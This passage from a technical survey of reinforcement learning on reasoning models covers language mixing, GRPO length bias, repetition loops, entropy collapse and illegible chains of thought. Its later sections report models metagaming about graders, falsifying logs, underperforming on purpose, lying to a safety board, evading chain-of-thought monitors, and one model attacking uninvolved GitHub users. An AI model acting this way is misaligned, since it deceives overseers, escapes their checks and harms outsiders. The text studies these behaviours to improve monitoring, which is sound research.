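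The best evidence for combination comes from a small network that Li and colleagues trained to predict, from the model's internal activations, whether a switch would help. Using its predictions to block some switches and force others raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on Gaokao Cloze. Two-thirds of the interventions on Gaokao Cloze favoured English, although Chinese is the stronger language there, so using more of the stronger language does not explain the gain. However, each test used about a fifth of the benchmark's problems, or roughly 24 for Gaokao Cloze, so the 2.9-point gain there amounts to less than one problem.

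The training experiments give clearer evidence that models switch because they are stronger in another language. In the Ukrainian run by Park and colleagues, accuracy rose by 17.1 points on Ukrainian questions but only 0.6 on English ones. Since the model had hardly improved at mathematics in English, much of its progress on Ukrainian questions must have come from an ability it already had. It also learned something besides the switch, because a reward for staying in the question's language lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points. In the Korean run, the model gained 14.5 points while still writing mostly in Korean.

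The scores Huang, Ding and colleagues report for each language show the same thing. On MATH500, the model trained on German questions scored between 60.1% and 62.8% in all six languages. The model trained on English questions scored 62.7% in English but between 50.9% and 56.6% in the others. Compared with training on English questions, training on German ones raised scores in the other languages to about the English level and left the English score about the same. Huang, Ding and colleagues suggest that German grammar may encourage more general reasoning strategies, but a habit of reasoning in English is enough to explain the MATH500 results. That habit doesn't fully explain the results on MGSM, a multilingual set of school problems, because the model trained on German also did better in English there, scoring 91.0% against 85.8%.

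Current models do not reason equally well in every language, so a preference for English can help them. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2026) gave models questions in nine languages other than English and compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the question's language. Larger models understood the questions much better, but they still reasoned far worse in those languages than in English. Modest fine-tuning on translated reasoning narrowed the gap more effectively than large amounts of further English training. The advantage of English therefore seems to come from the training data, and better data could weaken the incentive to switch. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues also found that prompting models to think in the user's language made the reasoning easier to check but lowered accuracy.

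Some results fit neither explanation. Li and colleagues cite Xie and colleagues (2025), who concluded from a smaller model and a single set of logic puzzles that mixing harms reasoning. Mixing could still spread despite this harm if it accompanied success for some other reason. In the Tina run, mixing rose from 25% to 100% on English questions, where the model was presumably already using its stronger language. In the same study, the larger models that had learned from R1 never mixed on English questions. If the Tina figures hold up in a bigger sample, either switching itself helped that small model or mixing spread without helping.

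### Mixing in models from 2026

These experiments used small models or early reasoning models, but newer models still mix languages. In February 2026, OpenAI published a system card (a safety report that accompanies a release) for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It includes measurements by the safety lab Apollo Research, which tested a nearly final version for deception and sabotage. Of the model's reasoning tokens, 0.55% were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. In a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens, that is about 55 tokens instead of one or two.

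Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense in place of the English ones, which resembles the phrase-level switches in QwQ-32B-Preview. They were also more frequent when the reasoning had degenerated into repetitive loops, which suggests that some of the mixing is a symptom of reasoning that has already gone wrong. The figures don't show whether the words helped, or whether reinforcement learning introduced them. The stronger-language explanation is less convincing here than for a model answering Ukrainian questions, because the surrounding reasoning was already in English. Counting scripts also misses switches into Spanish, German and other languages that use the Latin alphabet, so the true amount of mixing could be higher.

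A model that rarely mixes languages can still be hard to monitor, because it can leave information out of its reasoning while writing ordinary English. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it.

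## Why do outputs grow longer, repeat and collapse?

*DeepSeek-R1* shows that R1-Zero's average response length on the training questions also rose steadily during training, along with its accuracy. DeepSeek attributes the growth to the model learning to check its work and try other approaches. Both length and accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length. The old limit had probably been cutting off solutions that would have been right, so at least some of the extra length was useful.

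In other runs, length has little to do with accuracy. In one run in *Logic-RL* (2025), responses kept getting longer while accuracy and reward stayed flat. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response length of two models fell during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that responses shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO. When the researchers also rewarded the reasoning but set no length penalty, responses grew until training became unstable.

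### Useful and wasted length

Length can change because of the reward or because of the loss, the formula that turns rewards into updates. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested each cause on a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. When they changed only the loss, responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO, a variant that clips whole outputs instead of single tokens. They then kept GSPO and changed the training questions. Responses shrank on a set of image questions but grew when the researchers added mathematics problems that need more reasoning.

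When longer solutions succeed more often, the reward makes them more common. This growth is useful on the questions where it starts, but it can spread to questions that don't need it. *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked questions that a model already solved every time when training began. All the outputs for such a question have an advantage of zero, so training on that question doesn't push the model towards longer responses. The responses still grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "however" became more frequent on easy problems as well as hard ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learns these habits on hard problems and then applies them everywhere.

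Much of the extra length is unnecessary. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model while cutting short its unusually long answers to questions it always solved. Its average response on AIME 2024 fell from 15,498 tokens to 3,342, while its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 43.1%. Some of the accuracy gain must come from the additional reinforcement learning.

### The length bias in GRPO

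The way the loss is averaged over tokens can affect output length. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in each output, then over the outputs, so each token's share of the update is the output's advantage divided by the output's length.

| Output | Advantage | Length in tokens | Push per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | +1 | 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Right, long | +1 | 10,000 | +0.0001 |
| Wrong, short | −1 | 1,000 | −0.001 |
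| Wrong, long | −1 | 10,000 | −0.0001 |

In 2025, Liu and colleagues, who studied R1-Zero's base model, identified a length bias in GRPO. It favours short answers when they are right but long ones when they are wrong, because each token in a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer output also has more tokens to penalize, so the penalties sum to −1 at either length. The sum is right, but dividing by length still introduces a bias, because the exact gradient of expected reward gives every token the full advantage regardless of length. The division has the same effect as shrinking the advantage of long outputs, so each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 1,000.

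The bias does not necessarily raise the average length. Suppose the policy can write only the four outputs in the table, and each is equally likely. An update raises the probability of the short right answer and lowers that of the short wrong one by the same amount. The probabilities of the two long answers also change by equal and opposite amounts, so the average length stays the same. But wrong answers become longer on average, and right ones become shorter.

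In this simple model, the effects cancel whenever length is unrelated to correctness within a group. Liu, Yin and colleagues similarly consider the bias "not very significant" in ordinary GRPO, because the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance. If short outputs succeed more often, the bias can shorten responses. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes this problem in a model that detects objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have a positive advantage, and GRPO pushed the model toward listing fewer objects.

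To test their account, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). Responses grew under both methods while the reward was rising. When the reward levelled off, they kept growing only under GRPO. On test problems, the model trained with Dr. GRPO also wrote much shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO, as their account predicts. Dr. GRPO stops dividing by length and also stops dividing advantages by the standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

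Two other results also link wrong answers to longer outputs. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to school mathematics questions averaged 281 tokens before GRPO training and 295 after, while right answers stayed at about 212. The second result is weak because it comes from only 100 questions.

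Being wrong can make a response long, so long wrong answers alone are not a sign of bias. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses to each problem and found that the longer ones typically contained a serious early mistake, from which the model rarely recovered. Wrong answers also run longer in very different kinds of models. Fatemi and colleagues report that on MATH500, wrong answers from Phi-4, which is not a reasoning model, averaged 1,107 tokens, while right ones averaged 529.

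Fatemi and colleagues also propose that outputs tend to grow because an update on a wrong answer makes its end marker less probable. But the same update lowers the probability of every other token in the answer. When an earlier token becomes less probable, the alternatives at that point become more probable, including the end marker. The effect on the answer's own end marker therefore doesn't determine by itself whether outputs get longer.

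Their experiment is more persuasive than this argument. They took four olympiad problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved and trained it on them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies. Every output failed and earned the same reward of −0.5, yet responses grew longer, so success cannot explain the growth. They also note that the loss fell as length rose, but this is weaker evidence, since their formula makes the loss on a wrong answer smaller when the answer is longer. The result also doesn't carry over directly to GRPO, which gives every output an advantage of zero when all of them fail.

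It is unclear whether the length bias helped make R1-Zero's outputs longer. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each output as a unit and does not divide by its length. If DeepSeek's code follows that formula, the bias cannot have contributed. But code can differ from the published formula. Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO, and all five divide by response length, although the PPO formula does not.

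Removing the division by answer length can make training less stable. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied the alternative used in *DAPO*, which averages over all the tokens in a group. If wrong answers average 3,000 tokens and right ones 1,000, each wrong answer has, on average, three times as much weight in the update as a right one.

Which method works better depends on the model. With Qwen3-1.7B, whose wrong answers were much longer than its right ones, averaging over all tokens led to a larger late decline. Accuracy across six benchmarks fell from a peak of 48.4% to 43.5%, compared with a fall from 48.1% to 46.1% under standard GRPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better with averaging over all tokens. Its responses varied more in length, so the low weight that standard GRPO gives each token in a long response did more harm.

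### What a hard limit adds

Developers also set a maximum length for each output. An output that reaches the limit usually has no final answer, so it gets no reward even if its reasoning was sound. *DAPO* reports that training became more stable when the researchers excluded these cut-off outputs from the update.

Training with a limit on response length can raise the reward without improving the model's reasoning. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off some 40% of responses at the start of training. Overall accuracy rose from then on, but the accuracy of the responses that finished fell sharply over the first 100 steps. The model can earn more reward by finishing more responses, even if a smaller share of them are right. For example, if 60% of responses finish and half of those are right, overall accuracy is 30%. If 90% later finish and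 45% of those are right, overall accuracy rises to 40.5%.

A policy can adapt to a length limit quickly. In *PAEC* (2026), the limit cut off about a tenth of responses at first, but that share soon fell to a low level. If the limit is too tight, though, the model gets no signal from many questions. When *DLER* (2025) imposed a short limit, nearly half of the questions initially had all 16 outputs receive zero reward.

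A hard length limit discourages long outputs, but GRPO's length bias weakens the penalty on long outputs that are wrong. An output cut off at 8,000 tokens with an advantage of −1 gets only −1/8,000, or −0.000125, per token. The limit also makes length curves harder to interpret. A flat curve may mean only that the policy has adapted to the limit, and length can rise quickly once developers relax it, as R1-Zero's did at step 8,200.

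### How repetition feeds itself

Some outputs reach the length limit because the model is stuck in a loop. Language models learn from existing text that patterns tend to continue, so each copy of a sentence makes another copy more probable. If the chance of another copy levels off at 99%, the model will write about 100 more copies on average. At 99.9%, it will write about 1,000. For a 20-token sentence, 1,000 copies take 20,000 tokens, which is more than many limits allow.

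An outcome reward normally discourages loops, because an output that never reaches an answer gets no reward. But the correction is weak once the loop has started, for two reasons. GRPO divides the penalty by the output's length, so each token in a very long output receives little of it. An update also barely changes a token that the policy is almost certain to write, because the size of the update is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. A token at 99.9% gets about 1/500 of the update that a token at 50% gets. Training therefore mainly changes the less certain tokens that lead into the loop.

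Training can also reinforce a loop directly, like any other useless wording, if the policy breaks out of it and answers correctly.

Researchers have measured a runaway loop most closely in on-policy distillation, a different kind of training. A student model writes the outputs, and a stronger teacher model scores each token. The token's advantage is

A = log p_teacher − log p_student

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 90% and the student gives it 60%, the advantage is +0.41, and swapping the two probabilities makes it −0.41.

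Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, trained three pairs of student and teacher models on mathematics problems. At first, the students' accuracy improved and their outputs were rarely repetitive. Then, within about 30 steps, nearly all training outputs began to reach the length limit. The share with highly repetitive endings rose from almost zero to between 30% and 60%, and accuracy on MATH500 dropped suddenly. This happened in all three pairs.

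The teacher is also a language model, so it too gives a high probability to the next copy of a repeated passage. Repeated tokens had larger advantages than other tokens throughout training, but at first they were too rare to matter. As they became more common, they contributed more to each update, which made the student repeat itself even more. After the collapse, they made up about 30% of all tokens, and their average advantage was four to nine times that of the rest.

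As repetitive loops filled the text and made it useless, both the student and the teacher assigned it higher log-probabilities, and the teacher's rose more. Low perplexity therefore does not show that an output is sound.

This feedback depends on how distillation assigns credit. The teacher scores each token separately, and nothing checks the final answer, so an endless loop can keep receiving positive advantages. With an outcome reward, a loop that reaches the length limit receives zero reward, and its tokens get a negative advantage if any other output in the group succeeds. Luo and colleagues consider the failure specific to distillation, but it may also be a risk for other methods that reward tokens according to the probability a language model assigns them.

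### How gibberish can fall and then rise

The change was slower in Meta's code model, described in *CWM* (2025). The model has 32 billion parameters and went through reinforcement learning on 172 billion tokens of coding, mathematics and software engineering tasks. In the software engineering tasks, it works as an agent, running commands and editing files over many turns. According to the passage quoted earlier from Meta's report, gibberish could return through successful outputs after its early decline, mainly on these tasks.

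The size of the advantages helps explain how a few successes could matter. Suppose 8 of 16 solutions to a mathematics problem are right, and two of the wrong ones contain gibberish. Each wrong solution has an advantage of −1, so the total push on gibberish is −2. On a hard software task, only one of 16 attempts might succeed. If that attempt and one failed attempt contain gibberish, the total push is +3.87 − 0.26 = +3.61. This would almost cancel the combined push of −4 from two such mathematics problems.

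Progress on easier tasks may also remove some of the pressure against gibberish. Once a model solves a mathematics problem every time, all the advantages for that problem are zero, so the problem no longer trains the model to write clearly. Hard software tasks then make up more of the remaining signal. Attempts at these tasks are long, and unit tests check only the final code, so an agent can write nonsense between commands and still pass. This would fit the timing that Meta reports, although the quoted passage does not give this explanation.

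### Entropy collapse and explosion

*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that entropy drops early in reinforcement learning and that outputs become less varied as a result.

The fall in entropy tends to reinforce itself. Suppose that at some point in a solution the policy chooses between two words with probabilities of 80% and 20%, which gives an entropy of 0.50 nats. If the more common word succeeds slightly more often, training might move the probabilities to 95% and 5%, and entropy would fall to 0.20 nats. All 16 outputs in a group would then lack the rarer word about 44% of the time, compared with 3% before. Training can reinforce a word only when the policy writes it, so it has fewer chances to reinforce the rarer word as that word's probability falls.

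GRPO's clip adds to the imbalance because it usually limits an increase in a token's probability to 20% of its starting value. A token at 80% can therefore rise to 96% before the clip takes effect, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%.

Small changes to the training outputs can also lower entropy. When Wu and colleagues cut short unusually long answers, entropy declined rapidly even though they changed only about 0.5% of responses. The model's choices about when to write words such as "wait" became almost fixed. These words often begin a new line of reasoning, so the model was also losing some of its ability to explore.

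The opposite failure is entropy explosion, in which the next-token probabilities spread out until the policy produces nearly random text. One possible cause is too many negative updates. Lowering one token's probability raises the probabilities of the others, and if this happens often enough, unsuitable tokens become likely too. Averaging the loss over all tokens increases the risk when wrong answers are longer than right ones. Entropy bonuses, which some developers add to prevent collapse, can also cause an explosion if they are too large.

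Entropy can collapse or explode during training, and preventing one failure can cause the other. Verma describes this in successive versions of one search agent, a model that looks up information before it answers. Entropy collapsed at step 30 in the first version, and attempts to fix this made it explode in the second and third. In the fifth version, entropy still rose and fell, but the swings were smaller.

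Even without an explosion, sampling settings can make text incoherent by making unlikely tokens more common. One such setting is temperature, and raising it makes the model choose these tokens more often. DeepSeek lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning because higher values produced incoherent text.

Reward can also collapse after a long period of normal training. In *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions in many languages by searching for documents. When they used a multilingual version of an existing method, Search-R1, reward fell sharply from about step 160 and responses grew uncontrollably. They describe such growth as a common symptom of reasoning loops.

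Qi, Mo and colleagues point to an explanation by Deng and colleagues (2025), who studied collapse in Search-R1 itself. A wrong output can share most of its searches and reasoning with a right one, so making the wrong output less probable also makes the right one less probable. Qi, Mo and colleagues changed the reward to give partial credit and to penalize wrong answers that resembled one another. They also compared outputs across languages. With these changes, reward kept rising, and late in training, responses were about 12% shorter than under the older method. Because the changes were made together, the comparison does not show which one prevented the collapse.

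### When sampling and training software disagree

Some instability comes from the software. Developers usually generate the training outputs with one program, built for speed, and calculate the updates with another. Both load the same weights, but they may round numbers differently or add them in a different order, and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

Small differences add up over a long output. Suppose the probabilities that the two programs compute for each token differ by about 1%, in random directions. Over 10,000 tokens the differences typically add up to about 1 nat, so the two probabilities for the whole output differ by a factor of about 2.7. If every difference were in the same direction, the total would be 100 nats.

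Mismatch also makes the updates less accurate. The ratio ρ in the GRPO objective is meant to compare the current policy with the one that generated the text. But the training program often calculates both probabilities itself, so the ratio leaves out any difference between the training program and the sampler. For example, the sampler might generate an odd token 1% of the time when the training program gives it a probability of 0.1%. The token would then appear ten times as often as the training program's probability implies, and the update would not correct for this. If some of those outputs succeed, training reinforces a token that would rarely have appeared under the training program's probabilities.

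The ratio does correct another, more familiar mismatch. DeepSeek generated 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 batches, so it had already updated the policy 15 times before it trained on the last batch.

Yao and colleagues warned in 2025 that efficient training software can cause the hidden kind, leaving the model to learn from text that its current policy did not write. *When Speed Kills Stability*, also from 2025, linked this mismatch to training collapses. *Balanced Aggregation* cites both among a growing number of attempts to make training more stable.

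The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different subnetwork and change its probability substantially. Liu, Yin and colleagues explain that GSPO reduces this noise by averaging the log-ratios over the whole output. With random differences of 1% per token, the average over 10,000 tokens would be off by only about 0.01%. But GSPO also clips whole outputs and removes more wrong answers than right ones, which shortened responses in their experiment.

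Work from 2026 shows that speeding up sampling can create new mismatches. Verma describes a case in which compressing a model's weights changed which subnetworks processed its tokens while it generated training outputs. If outputs change after such a speed-up, Verma recommends first measuring the KL divergence from the uncompressed sampler and checking whether tokens still go to the same subnetworks.

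## How does a chain of thought become hard to read?

A model can also solve a task with reasoning that a person cannot follow, even when most of the words are ordinary English. This is harder to notice than loops or gibberish.

### Four kinds of illegibility

Strange reasoning takes four main forms, and a single trace can contain several of them.

| Kind | Example | What a reader can notice |
|---|---|---|
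| Ordinary words with shifted meanings | "watchers", for whoever may be checking the model's work | Only the context, since the word is normal |
| Clipped shorthand | "if Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops" | Missing grammar |
| Repeated stray words | "disclaim" or "illusions", over and over, where neither fits | Unusual word counts |
| Odd formatting | Long runs of dots, or a blank where a word should be | Unusual characters or spacing |

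The shorthand example comes from METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. In the test, an executive named Kyle is about to delete the AI system that the model is playing. Kyle is then caught in a life-threatening emergency, and the model can cancel the rescue, which it did not do in any of ten runs. A reader who knows this scenario can easily complete the fragment to mean that if Kyle is incapacitated, the deletion may not go ahead. Shorthand drops grammar but keeps most of the meaning, so a reader who has the prompt can often fill in the missing words.

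A shift in a word's meaning is harder to catch because the sentence still reads smoothly. In another excerpt from the same report, the model considers whether some stored programs might be invalid because of banned code libraries "or code illusions". The phrase could mean hidden faults in the code, but nothing in the excerpt confirms it.

The main public description of the odd formatting comes from Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who has read large amounts of raw reasoning through Apollo's work with OpenAI. Schoen described two patterns that appear from GPT-5 onward in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The models write long runs of dots or another repeated token, and they sometimes replace the last word of a sentence with a blank in quotation marks. The stray quotation marks in METR's GPT-5 trace, which contains "Ear illusions", look like the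 second pattern. Missing spaces, as in "needcheckfile", would also count as odd formatting.

### How o3's vocabulary changed during training

Most examples of strange reasoning come from finished models, so they don't show when the strangeness arose. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) compares checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training.

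They studied metagaming, which means reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the story in the prompt. They concentrated on five tests. In one, the model fills in a survey about which powers a future version of itself should have, then must send a copy of its answers to a safety board. Another gives it an impossible software task and checks whether it claims success. The other three test whether it falsifies logs, deliberately underperforms, or deceives its opponent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

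In these tests, the model came to refer to its overseers and graders by unexpected names, including "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Early checkpoints rarely used these words, but later ones used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario. A "watcher" might at first be part of the problem, such as something that checks an answer, but later it was more often someone who might be judging the model.

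The researchers measured the second change by having a language model judge what each use of a word referred to. The two changes multiply. Suppose "scoreboard" goes from 10 uses per million tokens to 30, while the share that refers to outside grading goes from 20% to 80%. Uses in the new sense then rise twelvefold, from 2 per million to 24, but a plain word count would show only a threefold increase.

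These measurements do not fully separate a change in vocabulary from a change in topic. Suppose the model always uses "watchers" for a tenth of the observers it mentions. If it mentions 30 observers inside the story and 10 outside it, a quarter of its "watchers" are outside. If it later mentions 90 outside and still 30 inside, the share rises to three-quarters, although the model names observers the same way as before. Metagaming did become more common during this training, which probably explains part of the shift. A cleaner measure would track which words the model chose across all its references to a grader. The choice of "aggregator" over "grader" would still be strange, whatever the trend.

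In the log test, metagaming became steadily more common while the number of reasoning tokens per response stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

### Why the new terms were hard to find

The study, which OpenAI published in March 2026, used two methods to find strange vocabulary. The first compares each word's frequency in the model's reasoning with its frequency in a collection of web text from 2017. Words that are hundreds of times more frequent in the reasoning stand out, such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows".

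Comparing word frequencies with those in web text works poorly for terms like "watchers" and "scoreboard". Finding these terms took extensive manual review, because someone had to notice that the model was no longer using a familiar word in its usual sense. In principle, a word's meaning can change completely without the word becoming more frequent, and the comparison would not detect the change.

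According to Schoen, the conspicuous words, such as "vantage" and "illusions", also became much more common during capabilities training, after starting at about their rate in the 2017 web text. Their frequency differed between tests, with "marinade" common in some and "illusions" in others. They were even more frequent, per reasoning token, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Because the five tests are deliberately strange situations, the GPQA result is evidence that the strange language was not just a response to confusing prompts.

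Some of the odd terms come from the prompts. The power survey contained a typo, "layer deployment" for "later deployment", and models reasoned about what a layer deployment might be. The prompt also mentioned AIDE, a framework for coding agents, which the researchers had included only for realism. Models confidently made up explanations of the name. Someone reading only the chain of thought could easily think the model had invented either term.

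### Words without a stable definition

The name "Redwood" shows how loose the new meanings can be. METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognized a test correctly but attributed it to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 used the name for nearly anything related to safety or evaluation. Across the five tests, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Sometimes it used the name while recalling similar tasks on subjects such as mine safety, which it may have made up. So when a model writes "this is from Redwood", it may be mistaken about who wrote the test, or it may mean only that this looks like a safety test.

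The same looseness affects words that a monitor would probably search for. The model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and sometimes did the same with "training" and "evaluation". Schoen and Nitishinskaya found it hard to answer even simple questions, such as whether the model thought it was being trained. They chose the broad term "metagaming" partly because the model's own words did not support finer distinctions.

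Schoen first planned to compile a dictionary of the model's strange terms, but their meanings depended too much on context. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Schoen informally estimated that many of the terms make sense about a third of the time. For example, "illusions" can be close to its English meaning when the model writes about giving an illusion of passing a test, but elsewhere "disclaim illusions" stands alone and seems to mean nothing. The uses closest to normal English are the easiest to understand, so the estimate may miss private meanings that no reader has worked out.

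Asking the model about the strange terms doesn't help much either. OpenAI's models reason in one channel and answer in another. When asked about the terms, the model replies in the answer channel, usually as if it had never seen them. The next section discusses whether the terms affect the reasoning.

This ambiguity makes it harder to prove that a model misbehaved on purpose. Probably the most time-consuming step in an earlier study with OpenAI was reading every chain of thought that seemed to show misconduct and checking for innocent interpretations. Even clearly written reasoning can fail to show why a model misbehaved. In one run of the power survey, the model wrote that this was obviously a disguised test of deception, explored several theories about what the test rewarded, and then gave the safety board false answers.

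### Repetition and safety training

The finished o3 sometimes repeats "disclaim", "illusions" and similar words at great length. Checkpoints from before safety training do this much less, so most of the repetition appeared later, and rewarding only correct answers may not be its main cause.

OpenAI trained o3 with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety policies when a request may be unsafe. Part of this training is supervised fine-tuning on example chains of thought. Unlike an outcome reward, this fine-tuning acts directly on the wording of the reasoning. Schoen first attributed all of the degradation to capabilities training, but now thinks safety training is largely responsible for the repeated words.

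This is surprising because supervised training seems to have made language mixing less common in Qwen2.5-32B. One possible explanation is that the examples came from a reasoning model that already used the odd words, so imitation would spread them further. Another is that safety training made loops slightly harder to leave, which is enough to make them much longer.

No one has tested either explanation, and the evidence for the stage itself comes from comparing one model before and after, mainly by reading transcripts. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to continue training from the same checkpoint with and without the supervised examples.

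Capabilities training still caused part of the problem. Excerpts from late in that stage already contain phrases such as "parted of conversation" and "inspect vantage of conversation", and one describes the final reward with the aside "(makes illusions)". Most likely, capabilities training spread the vocabulary and shifted its meanings, and a later stage turned some of it into long repetitions. If so, the most striking passages from o3 are poor evidence of what long reinforcement learning does by itself, and the subtler changes in meaning are better evidence.

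Safety training also changed how much the model wrote about oversight, but not in a consistent direction.

| Test | Metagaming late in capabilities training | Metagaming in the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Misconduct dropped alongside the fall in the log test, from 95.2% of responses to 0.7%. The model may have stopped reasoning about its graders or only stopped writing that reasoning down, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which.

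### What outsiders have seen of later models

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max draws on 81 transcripts with visible reasoning: 30 from scenarios like the one with Kyle, 20 from tests of strategies for subverting oversight, and 31 from research engineering tasks. METR checked whether the model underperformed on purpose or tampered with the tests. It found no sign of either making the model look less capable, but it noticed several instances of what it calls "non-standard language", with limited evidence that these were less common than in GPT-5.

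METR printed two excerpts as illustrations. They show that the odd phrasing continued after GPT-5, but not how common it was. OpenAI told METR that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, but METR did not verify this.

METR cannot freely publish what it reads. OpenAI had to review and approve the report before publication, although METR describes the review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. Lucas Sato of METR confirmed that the public report on GPT-5 omits some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) again had access to the raw chain of thought but published no excerpts. It reported that the model's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, and it credited OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought with reducing the pressure to hide this behavior.

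Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* notes that developers of most recent closed models withhold the raw reasoning so that competitors cannot train on it. Users instead see a smaller model's rewrite, which can remove the features this section describes. Schoen gives an example in which the raw reasoning described a challenge as annoying and the summary described it as exciting. The comparison was possible only because researchers had extracted hidden reasoning from several commercial models through a weakness that the developers have since fixed.

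Models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek's R1, don't have this restriction. OpenAI has also released one, gpt-oss-120b, but Schoen found none of o3's degraded language in it, so outside researchers can't use it to study the vocabulary directly.

### Legibility in the system cards of 2026

OpenAI's recent system cards focus more on monitorability than on legibility. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect a particular behavior from a model's reasoning. A monitor may still detect an intention to cheat in a garbled trace, and can miss it in a fluent trace that leaves it out. The counts of non-Latin script in the GPT-5.3-Codex card come closer to measuring legibility, but they cover only one kind of unusual text.

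In a post about how far models can control their chains of thought, OpenAI called the models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Zvi's *GPT 5.5* reports that GPT-5.5's monitorability was mostly similar to that of past models. But GPT-6 Astra scored lower on monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, according to Astra's card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

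In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI bases its concern about evasion largely on tests that instruct the model to evade its monitors, so strange language is probably not the main reason for that concern. OpenAI has seen no evidence of steganography (hidden reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text) and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

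OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also has a section on verbalized metagaming, the behavior that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied in o3. Measuring it requires recognizing references to a grader, even when the model uses words like "aggregator".

Schoen worries more about tidy reasoning than messy reasoning, because tidy reasoning may result from a developer training the model, directly or indirectly, to make its reasoning look acceptable. This concern is reasonable, but a model may also write clearly because it began reinforcement learning with good examples. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what pressure the developer applied to the reasoning.

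A chain of thought can also be readable but too long to check. Schoen cites an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, produced about 100 million tokens of reasoning in a single attempt at a cybersecurity test. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 5,000 hours to read it all, assuming three-quarters of a word per token. Partway through, the model began to focus on two real GitHub users who had nothing to do with the test, and it spent the rest of the run trying to attack them through their software. The confusion apparently began when the system condensed earlier text to make room for more.

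## Does the strange text help the model reason?

A reader can rarely tell from a strange passage whether the model needed it. A stray "marinade" may stand for a step in the argument or mean nothing. Researchers can test this by changing the text and checking whether the answers get worse. If they don't, developers could remove the strange text without loss, but otherwise someone has to work out what it means.

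### Six explanations

1a3orn's typology lists six causes of the strange text, which can operate together: a more efficient language, useless by-products, filler that clears the context, natural drift, deliberate concealment and conflicting habits. Concealment would mean that the model writes strangely so that people can't follow it. Conflicting habits are procedures that each work alone but interfere when one question triggers both, much as a distracted person puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge.

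| Explanation | Effect of deleting the strange text | Effect of rewriting it in plain English |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient language | Large loss of accuracy | Little loss, but more tokens |
| Useless by-products | Little or no loss | Little or no loss |
| Clearing the context | Some loss | Little loss if the new text is as long |
| Deliberate concealment | Loss if it contains hidden steps | Loss if the rewriter misses the hidden meaning |
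| Natural drift | Loss, since the words do ordinary work | No loss |
| Conflicting habits | No loss, perhaps a gain | No loss |

1a3orn predicts the effect of deletion only for efficient language, by-products and context clearing. The other entries follow from the logic of each explanation.

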